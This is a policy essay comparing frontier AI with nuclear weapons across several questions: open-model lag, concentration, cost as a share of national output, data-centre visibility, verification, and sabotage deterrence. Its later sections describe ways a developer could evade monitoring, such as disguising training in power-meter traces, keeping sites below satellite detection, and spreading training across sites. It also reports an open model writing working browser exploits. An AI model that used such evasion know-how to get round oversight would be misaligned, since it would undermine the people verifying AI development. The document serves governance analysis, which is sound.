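The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear bomb 49 months after the United States did. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones, whose developers don't release the weights, by an average of four months. By this comparison, AI looks about twelve times harder to keep from rivals than the bomb.

At 14 points a year, open models' four-month lag behind closed models would equal a gap of about 4.7 points (14 × 4/12). Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points over the same period, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open model's current score, and the gap is how far the best closed model is now above that score. A four-month lag and an 8-point gap can both be right because progress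 comes in jumps rather than at a steady rate.

A model's lag in months sometimes does predict how many points it trails the best model by. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it matched a level that OpenAI had passed 4.4 months earlier, and it was 5.2 points below the best model, almost exactly what the trend predicts. The lag was a poor guide to the gap for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June, matching a model only 3.4 months older, though Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. On Epoch's index, GLM-5.2's lag was about seven months, so even the length of the lag depends on the choice of tests.

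Followers can stay the same number of months behind the leaders and still fall further behind in capability if the leaders start improving faster. Before reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, the frontier rose by only about 6 points a year, so a four-month lag would have meant a gap of 2 points. The same lag now means a gap of more than 4 points.

It is also hard to say how much a few points matter in practice. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* tests models on difficult tax work and counts an attempt as a pass only if it meets 95% of the marking scheme. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passes 10.8% of the time, while Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and Mistral Large 4 never pass. A model can be nearly as good in general and still useless for a job with strict standards. But this is one test of one profession, from a company that sells data to AI developers, and GPT-6 Astra passes only 4.8%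 of the time, so the result is weak evidence about open models as a class.

Other measurements suggest that four months is a low estimate. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that the outside companies that host open models may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, cites a range of three to seven months on Epoch's index since DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. It criticizes such comparisons for using simple set-ups without the coding tools that developers train their models to use. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities alone, as of October 2026. A fair estimate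 for the overall lag might be four to eight months, which is still far shorter than 49.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that the two figures measure different things. The Soviet figure of 49 months is how long a second state took to reach a fixed milestone, while the AI figure is the lag between two groups of developers that are both still advancing. The followers also include companies that give their models to everyone. A closer match would be how long a second country took to reach a fixed level of AI capability. In Epoch's September scores, the first model from outside the United States to reach GPT-4's level was Mistral Large 2, in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4 came out. Alibaba got there two months later. By this measure, AI still reached a second country faster than the bomb did, but by about three times rather than twelve.

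### Tens of firms and countries

Klyman and Piliero write that AI development is "diffuse, spanning tens of firms and countries", and infer that its spread will be much harder to reduce. That description is fair for useful AI. By September 2026, at least 14 developers in Epoch's table had matched or passed the original GPT-4, and Epoch does not score every model. Luong reported in March 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen models alone had more than 100,000 derivatives on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that took Anthropic past $65 billion in annualised revenue. People in any country with an internet connection can get a capable model without building one.

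The claim is much less accurate about the frontier, where there are six to ten firms in two countries, not tens of either. Only three countries in Epoch's table meet even the lower standard of matching GPT-4: the United States, China and France. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train the frontier models in Epoch's database. Klyman and Piliero partly concede this when they say that America's and China's share of the world's compute allows the two powers "to decide what controls should be placed on advanced AI systems". If two governments could decide that, development is not diffuse in the sense that matters for control.

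Comparing the two states that build frontier AI with the nine that have nuclear weapons overstates the likeness, because the counts use different standards. Frontier AI means the best models at a given date, whereas a state counts as nuclear if it has any bomb, even a crude one. If only the leading states count, there are two for each technology, since the United States and Russia own close to nine-tenths of the world's warheads. If every state above a fixed threshold counts, there are nine nuclear states and at least three with a developer at GPT-4's level. Few states build either technology by either standard, so the defenders of the comparison are right on this narrow point.

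Few actors have built either technology, but for different reasons. Many states could have built a bomb and decided not to, while hardly any state is known to have turned down a frontier developer that was within reach. France has an ambitious national champion and is still more than a year behind, mainly because of cost and access to chips. Nuclear restraint can end when a government changes its mind. Countries that are behind in AI already want to catch up but are held back by the difficulty, so anything that makes frontier models cheaper to build would help them do so.

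### How much the followers matter

Even if the frontier is concentrated, controlling it might not limit harm. AI Frontiers argues that fast followers may be good enough for most business, most crime and most core military functions, such as intelligence and logistics. If so, a government could not limit the uses that matter by controlling a small group of companies.

If open models lag the frontier by six months, they will reach any dangerous level of capability on the index six months after the first closed model does. Concentration at the frontier therefore delays the point at which anyone can download a dangerous model, but does not prevent it. Hardware stops being an obstacle soon afterwards. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

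Cybersecurity already provides evidence of this. The source code for a fix to the Firefox browser can become public before users receive the update, and anyone who understands the fix can work out the flaw it repairs. In October 2026 Epoch reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each and without anyone needing access to a leading American company.

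The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest here. An old bomb is also dangerous, but each state that followed the first had to repeat most of the work of building one, and five states had tested a bomb 19 years after the first test. In AI, the first developer to publish a model at a given level does that work for everyone else.

Even a six-month delay can be useful. Anthropic initially limited access to one of its Mythos models so that trusted organisations could repair weaknesses in their software first, which only makes sense if attackers will not have an equal model for a while. AI Frontiers also says that export controls provide time before competitors catch up, and that the policy question is how to use it. How much the delay helps depends on the danger, because six months is enough time to repair a software flaw but probably not to remove a society's vulnerability to a new disease.

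The companies just behind the frontier are also few. The open-weight models closest to the frontier in 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Alibaba publishes many of its models but has offered some of its stronger ones, including Qwen3-Max, only as an online service. If a handful of companies did the same with all their best models, or if Beijing required them to, the models the public can download would fall further behind the frontier. Older models would remain in circulation permanently, but a few firms decide with each release whether the public can download new ones.

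### A few people with the power to release

Those decisions often rest with very few people. Gibbons, in War on the Rocks, likens the heads of AI companies to an American president with sole authority over a nuclear launch, since in both cases one person makes the choice for everyone else. She does not claim that the acts themselves are alike. A launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, whereas a released model does harm later, when other people misuse it at scale.

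In both cases this worries people close to the decision. Members of Congress have proposed laws to stop a president from ordering a nuclear first strike alone, and polls find that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority. Some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. Gibbons cites a *New Yorker* profile in which a former colleague of Sam Altman says Altman is not the one "who should have his finger on the button". Dario Amodei has called for the government to be able to stop the release of risky models, which would remove some of his own control over that decision.

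Gibbons thinks a president faces stronger checks than a company head does, though she allows that the presidential checks may not work well in practice. Impeachment and the 25th Amendment, which lets the vice-president and cabinet remove an unfit president, are far too slow to stop a launch, so in an emergency the real check is an officer who refuses the order. Company boards can act against a chief executive, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within days. The gap between the two sets of checks may be narrower than Gibbons suggests, mostly because the checks on a president are weak during a launch decision.

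Having more frontier AI developers would reduce the danger that a few individuals hold too much power, but increase the danger that somebody releases a model that nobody should release. If the head of each company has a one in ten chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases such a model is 19% with two companies, 47% with six and 65% with ten. Real mistakes would not be independent, since companies use similar tests and watch each other, so the true increase would be smaller. Even so, one cautious chief executive can protect the public only while nobody else has a comparable model.

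Any one of nine governments could likewise start a nuclear war, but fear of retaliation gives each a strong reason to hold back. A company that releases a dangerous model faces lawsuits and bad publicity, but it may also gain customers. If it sells access and keeps the weights, it can correct a mistake by withdrawing the model, whereas Moonshot can't take back weights it has published.

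## What each programme costs as a share of national output

Cost helps explain why so few developers are near the AI frontier, and it deterred some countries, including Sweden and Switzerland, from building a nuclear bomb. The costs of the two programmes are hard to compare, though, because eighty years of inflation and economic growth separate them.

Estimates of the Manhattan Project's cost in modern dollars are inconsistent. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending to the end of 1945 at $1.89 billion, or $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars. Stine's (2009) report for the US Congress, *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, starts from $2.2 billion because it includes 1946. It converts this to only $22 billion in 2008 dollars, although prices had risen by about a third since 1996. The historian Alex Wellerstein gets $30 billion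 in 2012 dollars, using an index based on wages. A share of national output avoids this problem because it compares each year's spending with what the country produced that year. It is also a better guide to how much of its economy a country devoted to the project.

### Two billion dollars, mostly for factories

Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on making fissile material. Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the army built its uranium enrichment plants, cost $1.19 billion, or 63% of the total to the end of 1945. Hanford in Washington State, which produced plutonium, cost $390 million (21%). The Los Alamos design laboratory cost $74 million (4%). The rest paid for raw materials, research elsewhere, overheads and heavy-water plants kept as a backup.

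Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, notes that nearly three-quarters of the money went on building plants and the rest on running them. He concludes that the bomb was arguably more an industrial project than a scientific one. He thinks this explains Germany's failure to build a bomb better than any gap in German physics does, since Germany never got as far as an industrial programme.

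According to Stine, the Manhattan Project's costliest year took 0.4% of American output and 1% of federal spending. She dates that year to 1946, but her percentages fit 1944 or 1945 better. They imply that federal spending was around 40% of output, which was true in those two years, but by 1946 it had fallen to about a quarter. Brookings names 1944 as the peak year, and Statista's *Manhattan Project monthly expenditure* puts the peak in the middle of that year. American output in 1944 was about $225 billion, so 0.4% was roughly $0.9 billion. Across all five years, the project's $2.2 billion was about 0.2% of output.

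The United States spent more than three times as much on tanks, according to Brookings' figures, so this was not an extraordinary sum by wartime standards. It stood out mainly against officials' original estimate of $148 million.

The arsenal that followed cost far more. *Atomic Audit*, the 1998 book from the Brookings study, puts American spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars. That averages nearly $100 billion a year, between four and five times the total cost of the Manhattan Project. Most of the money went on missiles, aircraft and submarines to deliver the warheads.

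### What four companies are spending

The usual measure of AI spending is the capital expenditure of Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, which is their spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, power supply and chips. The four spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to the *Financial Times*.

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) adds up the companies' forecasts for 2026. In January they totalled at least $640 billion. By the end of October, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Alphabet $195 to 205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 to 145 billion, for a total of $720 to 740 billion. The four had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 to 225 billion for the last quarter. That looks achievable, since they spent $210 billion in the third.

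The Joint Economic Committee's *Q4 2025 GDP Update* (2026) puts American output, at an annual rate, at $29.8 trillion in the fourth quarter of 2024, $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025 and $31.5 trillion in the fourth quarter of 2025. Linear interpolation for the first two quarters of 2025 gives an average of about $30.9 trillion for the year, so the companies' $410 billion was 1.3% of output.

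The 2026 figure depends on an assumption about growth. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output in current dollars grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter. If growth over the whole year is between 4% and 7%, average output will be between $32.3 trillion and $32.9 trillion, and the companies' spending will be 2.2% or 2.3% of it.

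| Programme | Spending in the year | US output | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, average of 1942–46 | $0.44 billion | about $210 billion | 0.2% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | about $0.9 billion | about $225 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo moon programme, peak year (1966) | $3.0 billion | about $815 billion | 0.4% |
| Four companies, 2025 | $410 billion | about $30.9 trillion | 1.3% |
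| Four companies, 2026 (forecast) | $720–740 billion | about $32.6 trillion | 2.2–2.3% |

At face value, then, the four companies are spending more than five times the Manhattan Project's peak share of the economy.

### A narrower estimate

That ratio is not a fair comparison, partly because the companies report worldwide spending, including spending on data centres abroad. Their American data centres also contain imported chips. When a company installs a Taiwanese-made chip in Virginia, statisticians count it as investment and then subtract it as an import, so it adds little to American output.

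Much of the spending also has nothing to do with frontier AI. Amazon's total includes its warehouses. In the third quarter of 2026, its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion in spending, or about 65%. Cloud divisions also spend part of this on ordinary storage and computing for other businesses.

The assets also earn money, which Oak Ridge never did. A data centre can serve paying customers after it has trained a model. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and Microsoft's Azure revenue rose 48% to $33.2 billion, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*.

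However, two omissions lower the total. It leaves out Oracle, CoreWeave, xAI and every Chinese developer, as well as money that the companies have promised but not yet spent. Fitzgerald quotes Alphabet's disclosure of $924 billion in future purchase commitments, more than four times its capital expenditure for the year.

The companies do not report spending on frontier training and research separately, so any narrower figure rests on assumptions. One estimate starts with $730 billion and subtracts the 35% of Amazon's spending that falls outside AWS, leaving about $650 billion. If between half and three-quarters of this is for AI, and developers use 10 to 30% of the AI share to train and research frontier models, the result is between $33 billion and $146 billion, or 0.1 to 0.45% of American output.

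A second method starts with one developer's spending. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. If that $5 billion doubled each year, it would reach $20 billion in 2026, and four American developers each spending that much would spend $80 billion in total, or 0.25% of national output. If it tripled each year, the total would be $180 billion, or 0.55%. Neither method includes researchers' pay. The first counts the full price of chips in the year they are bought, while the second counts the cost of using chips for a year.

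These are rough guesses, and their overlap is weak evidence, but they suggest that frontier training and research takes a share of national output similar to the Manhattan Project's, perhaps somewhat below the project's peak. Defenders of the nuclear comparison can reasonably claim that the two are similar in scale, but the total for all four companies doesn't show that frontier AI is already several times bigger.

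A defender could reasonably argue that the cost of entering the field should include data centres, which the narrow estimate leaves out. Someone has to build them before anyone can train a frontier model, and most of the Manhattan Project's money also went on plants. But the Manhattan Project had to pay for its plants in full, while an AI developer can rent part of a data centre whose other tenants pay for the rest.

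### What followers pay

As a share of national output, the cost of a first bomb did not fall steadily for the countries that came later. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) notes that Britain could not afford a full programme while it was fighting for survival during the war, so it sent its scientists to the American one. Britain built its own after the war, and when Winston Churchill returned to office in 1951, he learned that the previous government had spent about £100 million on atomic work with little parliamentary scrutiny. Over six years, that averaged a little over 0.1% of British output a year, and Britain had the help of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos.

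China spent a much larger share of its output. John Lewis and Xue Litai estimate in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) that its programme cost 10.7 billion yuan from 1955 to 1964. By later official estimates of Chinese output, this averaged a little under 1% a year, more than twice the Manhattan Project's share in its most expensive year. China was very poor, and the Soviet Union withdrew its help halfway through.

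Comparable figures for France and Pakistan are harder to establish. The French agency that made plutonium at Marcoule was also developing civilian power, so any estimate of the bomb's cost depends on how much of the agency's budget one assigns to weapons. Pakistan has never published proper accounts. It saved on research by using centrifuge designs that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had taken from a European enrichment company, but it still had to build the plant.

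Developers following the AI leaders report far smaller sums. DeepSeek said that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million. This figure covers only the rental value of the chips during the final training run and, as DeepSeek said, excludes earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated soon afterwards that the company had invested more than $500 million in chips, about a hundred times as much. The nuclear equivalent of DeepSeek's figure would be the cost of running Oak Ridge long enough to produce the uranium for one bomb, excluding the cost of building the plant.

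Whether the cost of entry is falling depends on what kind of model a follower wants. Better chips and algorithms keep reducing the cost of matching any particular model. A follower content with an open-weight model can download one for free, while no state ever got a working bomb that cheaply.

Staying at the frontier is getting more expensive. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 and still lost ground over the following year. Amazon has said it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.16 trillion for the big cloud companies. If American output grows to about $34 trillion, those two figures would be 2.9% and 3.4% of it.

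The cost of frontier AI is more like that of the later arms race than that of the Manhattan Project, in that it recurs. A country that copied the Nagasaki bomb in 1964 had a weapon that could still destroy a city, and it could stop there. Matching the other superpower's arsenal was far more expensive and required spending every year. A developer that wants to stay at the frontier also has to keep spending, because the frontier keeps advancing.

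### Taxpayers and investors

High cost limits who can take part, but it is weak evidence that two technologies are alike in any other way. Apollo took the same peak share of output as the Manhattan Project and more than twice the share of federal spending, at 2.2%, but this does not mean that a moon rocket resembles a bomb. The similarity in cost supports the earlier finding that few actors can build frontier AI, but it is not evidence about whether the results are equally dangerous.

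A programme's share of national output does not show who can stop the spending. The American government paid for the Manhattan Project and was its only customer. The president could have ended it with an order. Congress could in principle have refused the money, but the Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine calls a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the project.

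The money for AI comes from customers, shareholders and lenders. In the first nine months of 2026, the four companies' ordinary business brought in $498 billion in cash and their capital spending was $496.7 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026), from the Turkish financial site hisse.net. (Fitzgerald's figure for spending is higher, at $515 billion, probably because he also counts leases.) In the same months of 2025, they had $144 billion left after capital spending. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66 billion buying back their own shares in those months, but bought back none in 2026. LaC News24 reports that the four companies and Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds.

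A tax-funded programme ends when officials stop approving the money, even if they know little about it, whereas private spending continues unless they pass a law or intervene in some other way. Outside shareholders who object can sell their shares, but they cannot overrule the founders of Alphabet and Meta, who hold most of the votes in their companies. Lenders can refuse new loans or charge more for them, which matters more now that the companies have almost no spare cash from operations.

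Investors could therefore cut AI spending without intending to slow the technology, a risk the Manhattan Project did not face. LaC News24 reports that Alphabet's shares lost more than 12% in the first trading session after its third-quarter results, which showed it had spent more cash than it took in. A longer fall across the market would make borrowing more expensive and could force the companies to postpone new sites, though they could not stop at once because of commitments like Alphabet's.

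The data centres and chips that companies had already built would remain after a crash. Alphabet says its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years, and its data centres last longer. Owners might then rent out their chips at a discount, which would help developers behind the frontier. Developers that rely on outside investors, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, would probably suffer more than Google, which has a profitable advertising business. Fewer companies might remain at the frontier, while older levels of capability could become cheaper to reach.

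A cut in AI spending would also affect the wider economy. *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (RTTNews, 2026) quotes Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics, who expects American growth to depend increasingly on a boom in capital spending, driven partly by AI. If the four companies halved their 2026 spending, they would remove demand equal to about 1.1% of American output, although foreign chipmakers would bear some of the loss. A government facing a recession might decide to buy compute or lend to the developers. Taxpayers would then be financing frontier AI as they financed the bomb, and Congress could attach conditions to the money.

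## Large facilities that can be seen from outside

The companies' new data centres, where they train AI models, can be seen from outside. This greatly weakens the common objection to the nuclear comparison that nobody can watch software from outside, though the objection still holds for a finished model, which fits on a few disks. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes institutions for AI modelled on nuclear ones, largely because frontier training relies on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure".

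To monitor a site, an inspectorate has to find it, measure its capacity, and know what its operators are doing inside. It may do one of these tasks well and another badly.

### What gave nuclear sites away

The Manhattan Project's factories were enormous. The army took over about 59,000 acres of Tennessee for Oak Ridge, where a single enrichment building, K-25, covered 44 acres. Oak Ridge's electricity demand peaked at around 300 megawatts, roughly 1% of what American power stations were generating. Hanford was larger, at more than 370,000 acres. Water from the Columbia River cooled its three wartime reactors, each designed to produce 250 megawatts of heat.

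Germany and Japan could not photograph the American interior, so neither appears to have identified either site. The Soviet Union learned about the project from spies. Reconnaissance satellites, which the United States first used successfully in 1960, made large plants much harder to conceal, but analysts still had to recognise what they were looking at.

In the 1980s Iraq secretly built calutrons, machines that one of the Oak Ridge plants had used to separate uranium isotopes with huge magnets. Coalition aircraft bombed the main calutron plant in 1991 without knowing its purpose. After the war a defector described the programme, and that June inspectors photographed trucks carrying the equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired over the inspectors' heads.

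Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site, became public in August 2002, when an exiled opposition group named it and described it as a fuel factory. Four months later the Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, used commercial satellite photographs to argue that it was a centrifuge plant. Inspectors visited in 2003, and their swabs picked up particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran blamed second-hand parts from abroad, and later evidence largely supported that explanation, which helped expose Abdul Qadeer Khan's smuggling network.

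The American, British and French leaders revealed Iran's Fordow enrichment plant in September 2009, days after Iran had told the IAEA about it. Iran had dug the plant into a mountain near Qom, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which together would probably use less than a megawatt. Western intelligence agencies had been following the site for some time and have never fully explained how they found it.

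Isotopes are the most revealing of these signals, because one particle can show that somebody enriched uranium beyond a certain level, even years earlier. Heat reveals a reactor but is little help in detecting a small centrifuge plant. Purchases of special steel, magnets and pumps can expose a programme before it has produced anything. Herzog points out that a weapon can be assembled in a small laboratory, so monitors concentrate on the production of fissile material. Even there, people who talked did at least as much as instruments to expose Iraq's programme and Natanz.

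### From a photograph to megawatts

The largest AI sites now use more power than Oak Ridge did. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first in November at about 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the most that the computing equipment can draw. Colossus 2, which xAI built, follows at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824, also in IT power. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% at an Amazon site, so New Carlisle could need more than 1,200 megawatts, about four times Oak Ridge's peak. The site covers about 1,200 acres of former farmland.

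Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expects Microsoft to finish an even bigger site, of 2,263 megawatts, in Wisconsin in 2028.

Companies disclose few of these figures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its analysts estimate them. They learn of a site from news, permits or company statements, then search satellite images of the area for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The substation and generators give some idea of the site's power supply. Cooling is usually the best guide to how much power the chips can use, because nearly all the electricity they draw turns into heat that the building must remove.

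The analysts then count the cooling units and estimate each one's capacity from its type, floor area, and the number and width of its fans. They multiply the number of units by the capacity of each, then divide by a factor that accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies, to estimate the power used by the IT equipment. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit for the towers converts to almost exactly the same capacity.

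Most estimates are rougher. Epoch thinks about 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at the Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious fans outside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that Epoch has not published a detailed account of how it reads the images, which makes its work harder to repeat.

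Epoch estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30 to 78%. The remaining sites are missing mostly because Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, not because they are secret. Its best evidence comes from the United States, where local governments publish permits and owners are not trying to hide their sites. Epoch's success therefore does not show how well the same methods would work against a state that is trying to hide a facility, as Iran was with Fordow.

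### What 100,000 chips need

A facility with 100,000 of the B200 chips in Nvidia's GB200 servers would need about 250 to 290 megawatts of power. Each chip is rated at about 1,200 watts. Epoch multiplies that rating by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and other computing equipment, which gives about 2.09 kilowatts per chip, or 209 megawatts of IT power for the facility. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 40%.

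That is about a third of San Diego's average demand, and roughly what an aluminium smelter needs to produce 155,000 to 180,000 tonnes a year at 14 megawatt-hours per tonne. Heavy industry has many sites of this size, so an electricity bill alone would not identify an AI developer. The bill and the photographs together usually would, since a smelter does not have rows of chillers around it. An operator who generated power on site could keep the load off the public grid but would still have to get rid of the same heat.

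### Where satellites stop working

A developer can avoid detection by building a smaller data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for 10,000 H100-equivalents, a unit based on an Nvidia chip from 2022. A site that size has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a fairly small building. A site of about 1 megawatt can use the same chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one of about 100 kilowatts fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The study's image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. The threshold rests on this one study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

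Small data centres are too common to police, as critics say, but there are far fewer large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. The same estimate includes only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts. The IAEA already applies safeguards at about 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, so a verifier could reasonably hope to visit every large data centre.

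Facilities are harder to detect when they are deliberately hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out a secret site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though one near the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They estimate that on the order of a million AI chips have no traceable owner. Running at 40% of their rated speed, 10,000 H100s would take about two months to match Epoch's estimate of the computation used for GPT-4, and a little over six months to match its estimate for GPT-5. With enough skill and data, a cheater whose site was just small enough to stay hidden could therefore train a model on the scale of the previous year's best, but would struggle to keep up with the frontier.

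The power needed for a given amount of computing is also falling. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) reports that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If that continues for five years, a site that needs 10 megawatts today will need about one to do the same work. Better algorithms would reduce the requirement further.

Intelligence agencies found Iran's Fordow enrichment plant even though it probably used less power than a data centre with 1,000 H100s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar methods for AI: rewards and protection for whistleblowers, records from companies that sell data centre equipment, and inspections of suspicious buildings. Inspectors could also compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. None of these methods depends on seeing the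 site from space, but many require access that a government has to grant.

### Knowing what is done inside

The lack of radiation matters most once a monitor has found the site. A centrifuge hall keeps traces of any bomb-grade uranium it has made, but a data centre keeps no equivalent trace of a forbidden model it has trained. An operator can also use the same chips to train a model one hour and answer customers' questions the next. Occasional visits would therefore reveal very little, so a verifier would need instruments that stay on site or records it could check by rerunning some of the work.

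One possible instrument is an electricity meter outside the operator's control. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers metering ready for coarse detection but warns that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from workloads such as climate simulation. He found no published study of how often metering would raise false alarms.

Six months later, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gave a partial answer. During ordinary training, chips use a lot of power to calculate and then less while they exchange results, in a cycle that lasts about a second. This makes the whole building's power use ripple, but the rhythm drifts when chips overheat or slow down. Kimpson and colleagues track it with a method from sonar. In simulations where a site's operator claimed only to be serving customers, a meter taking at least two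 readings a second detected 96% or more of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate.

Of eight ways tested to disguise the training, only one beat the tracker. An operator who greatly varied the amount of work in each cycle could hide up to 73% of five-minute samples. Over a full day, the meter still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed to get an equally good model by 93 to 267%.

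The equipment would cost the verifier little, but false alarms could be expensive. A daily test with a 0.1% error rate at 1,000 sites would falsely flag about one site a day, each needing investigation. The main evidence comes from simulations, and other machinery with a similar rhythm can set off the detector. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and learns from its results, may be harder to detect because much of the computing goes to producing answers, as it does when the model serves customers.

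If instruments leave too much doubt, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors switch the chips off and check that they stay off. Cutting the power is easy when all the chips are in one building, but the owner loses the use of expensive equipment. At Epoch's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the example site of 100,000 chips would have cost about $8 billion.

### Training across many sites

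A developer could avoid building a large site by spreading training across several smaller ones. In ordinary training, chips exchange results after every step, which requires extremely fast connections. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for several steps before the sites combine their changes, so they send much less data. Belfield accepts that such advances would weaken his case for nuclear-style institutions.

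In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated the cost of training for a developer who keeps every site too small to require registration under a strict treaty. For one run about half the size of GPT-4's, training over ordinary internet connections cost around three times as much as training in one place. The extra cost rises steeply at larger scales, because combining many separate copies wastes more of the work. Rahman concludes that evasion is feasible but currently unattractive to companies that are not subject to such a rule. His estimates for larger runs extrapolate from much smaller experiments, so the costs near the frontier are very uncertain.

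Satellites cannot pick out small sites, and Rahman thinks that limiting internet speeds or monitoring traffic would be too easy to get around. He has more confidence in whistleblowers, intelligence work and a register of chips, since a less efficient operation needs more of them. Tracking chips from factory to site would be far more intrusive than satellite imagery, but it would work against both small and large sites. Uranium enrichment has also become easier to hide, moving from K-25's 44 acres to halls that fit inside a mountain, and nuclear monitors have had to rely more on tracking purchases and on informants.

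### Visible sites as targets

Anyone who can locate a data centre can also target it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the idea that the threat of sabotage could deter a state from racing to build superintelligence, builds on this vulnerability. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would sabotage such a project before it finished, because its success would threaten their survival whether or not the state kept control of the system.

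"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a series of increasingly severe attacks that a rival could make. The rival would start with espionage, and might then use insiders or hackers to corrupt the training without being noticed. It could then escalate to open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The paper describes missile strikes as probably unnecessary.

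Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its data centres from attack. No current defence would reliably stop a hypersonic missile from hitting one above ground. An underground one would take three to five times as long to build and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They would prefer that states agree not to fortify their sites, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also recommend clear warnings about what would provoke each kind of attack, sites far from cities, and inspections that separate dangerous projects from ordinary services.

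The upper part of this ladder depends directly on data centres resembling nuclear plants, because a missile needs a large, fixed target. Espionage and hacking depend on the resemblance much less, since a spy who can read a developer's internal messages can be useful wherever the chips are. At every level, though, the attacker has to know that a project is dangerous, which is much harder for outsiders to determine than a site's location or size. Without an agreement, a rival is also unlikely to get a meter it can trust onto the site's power cable.

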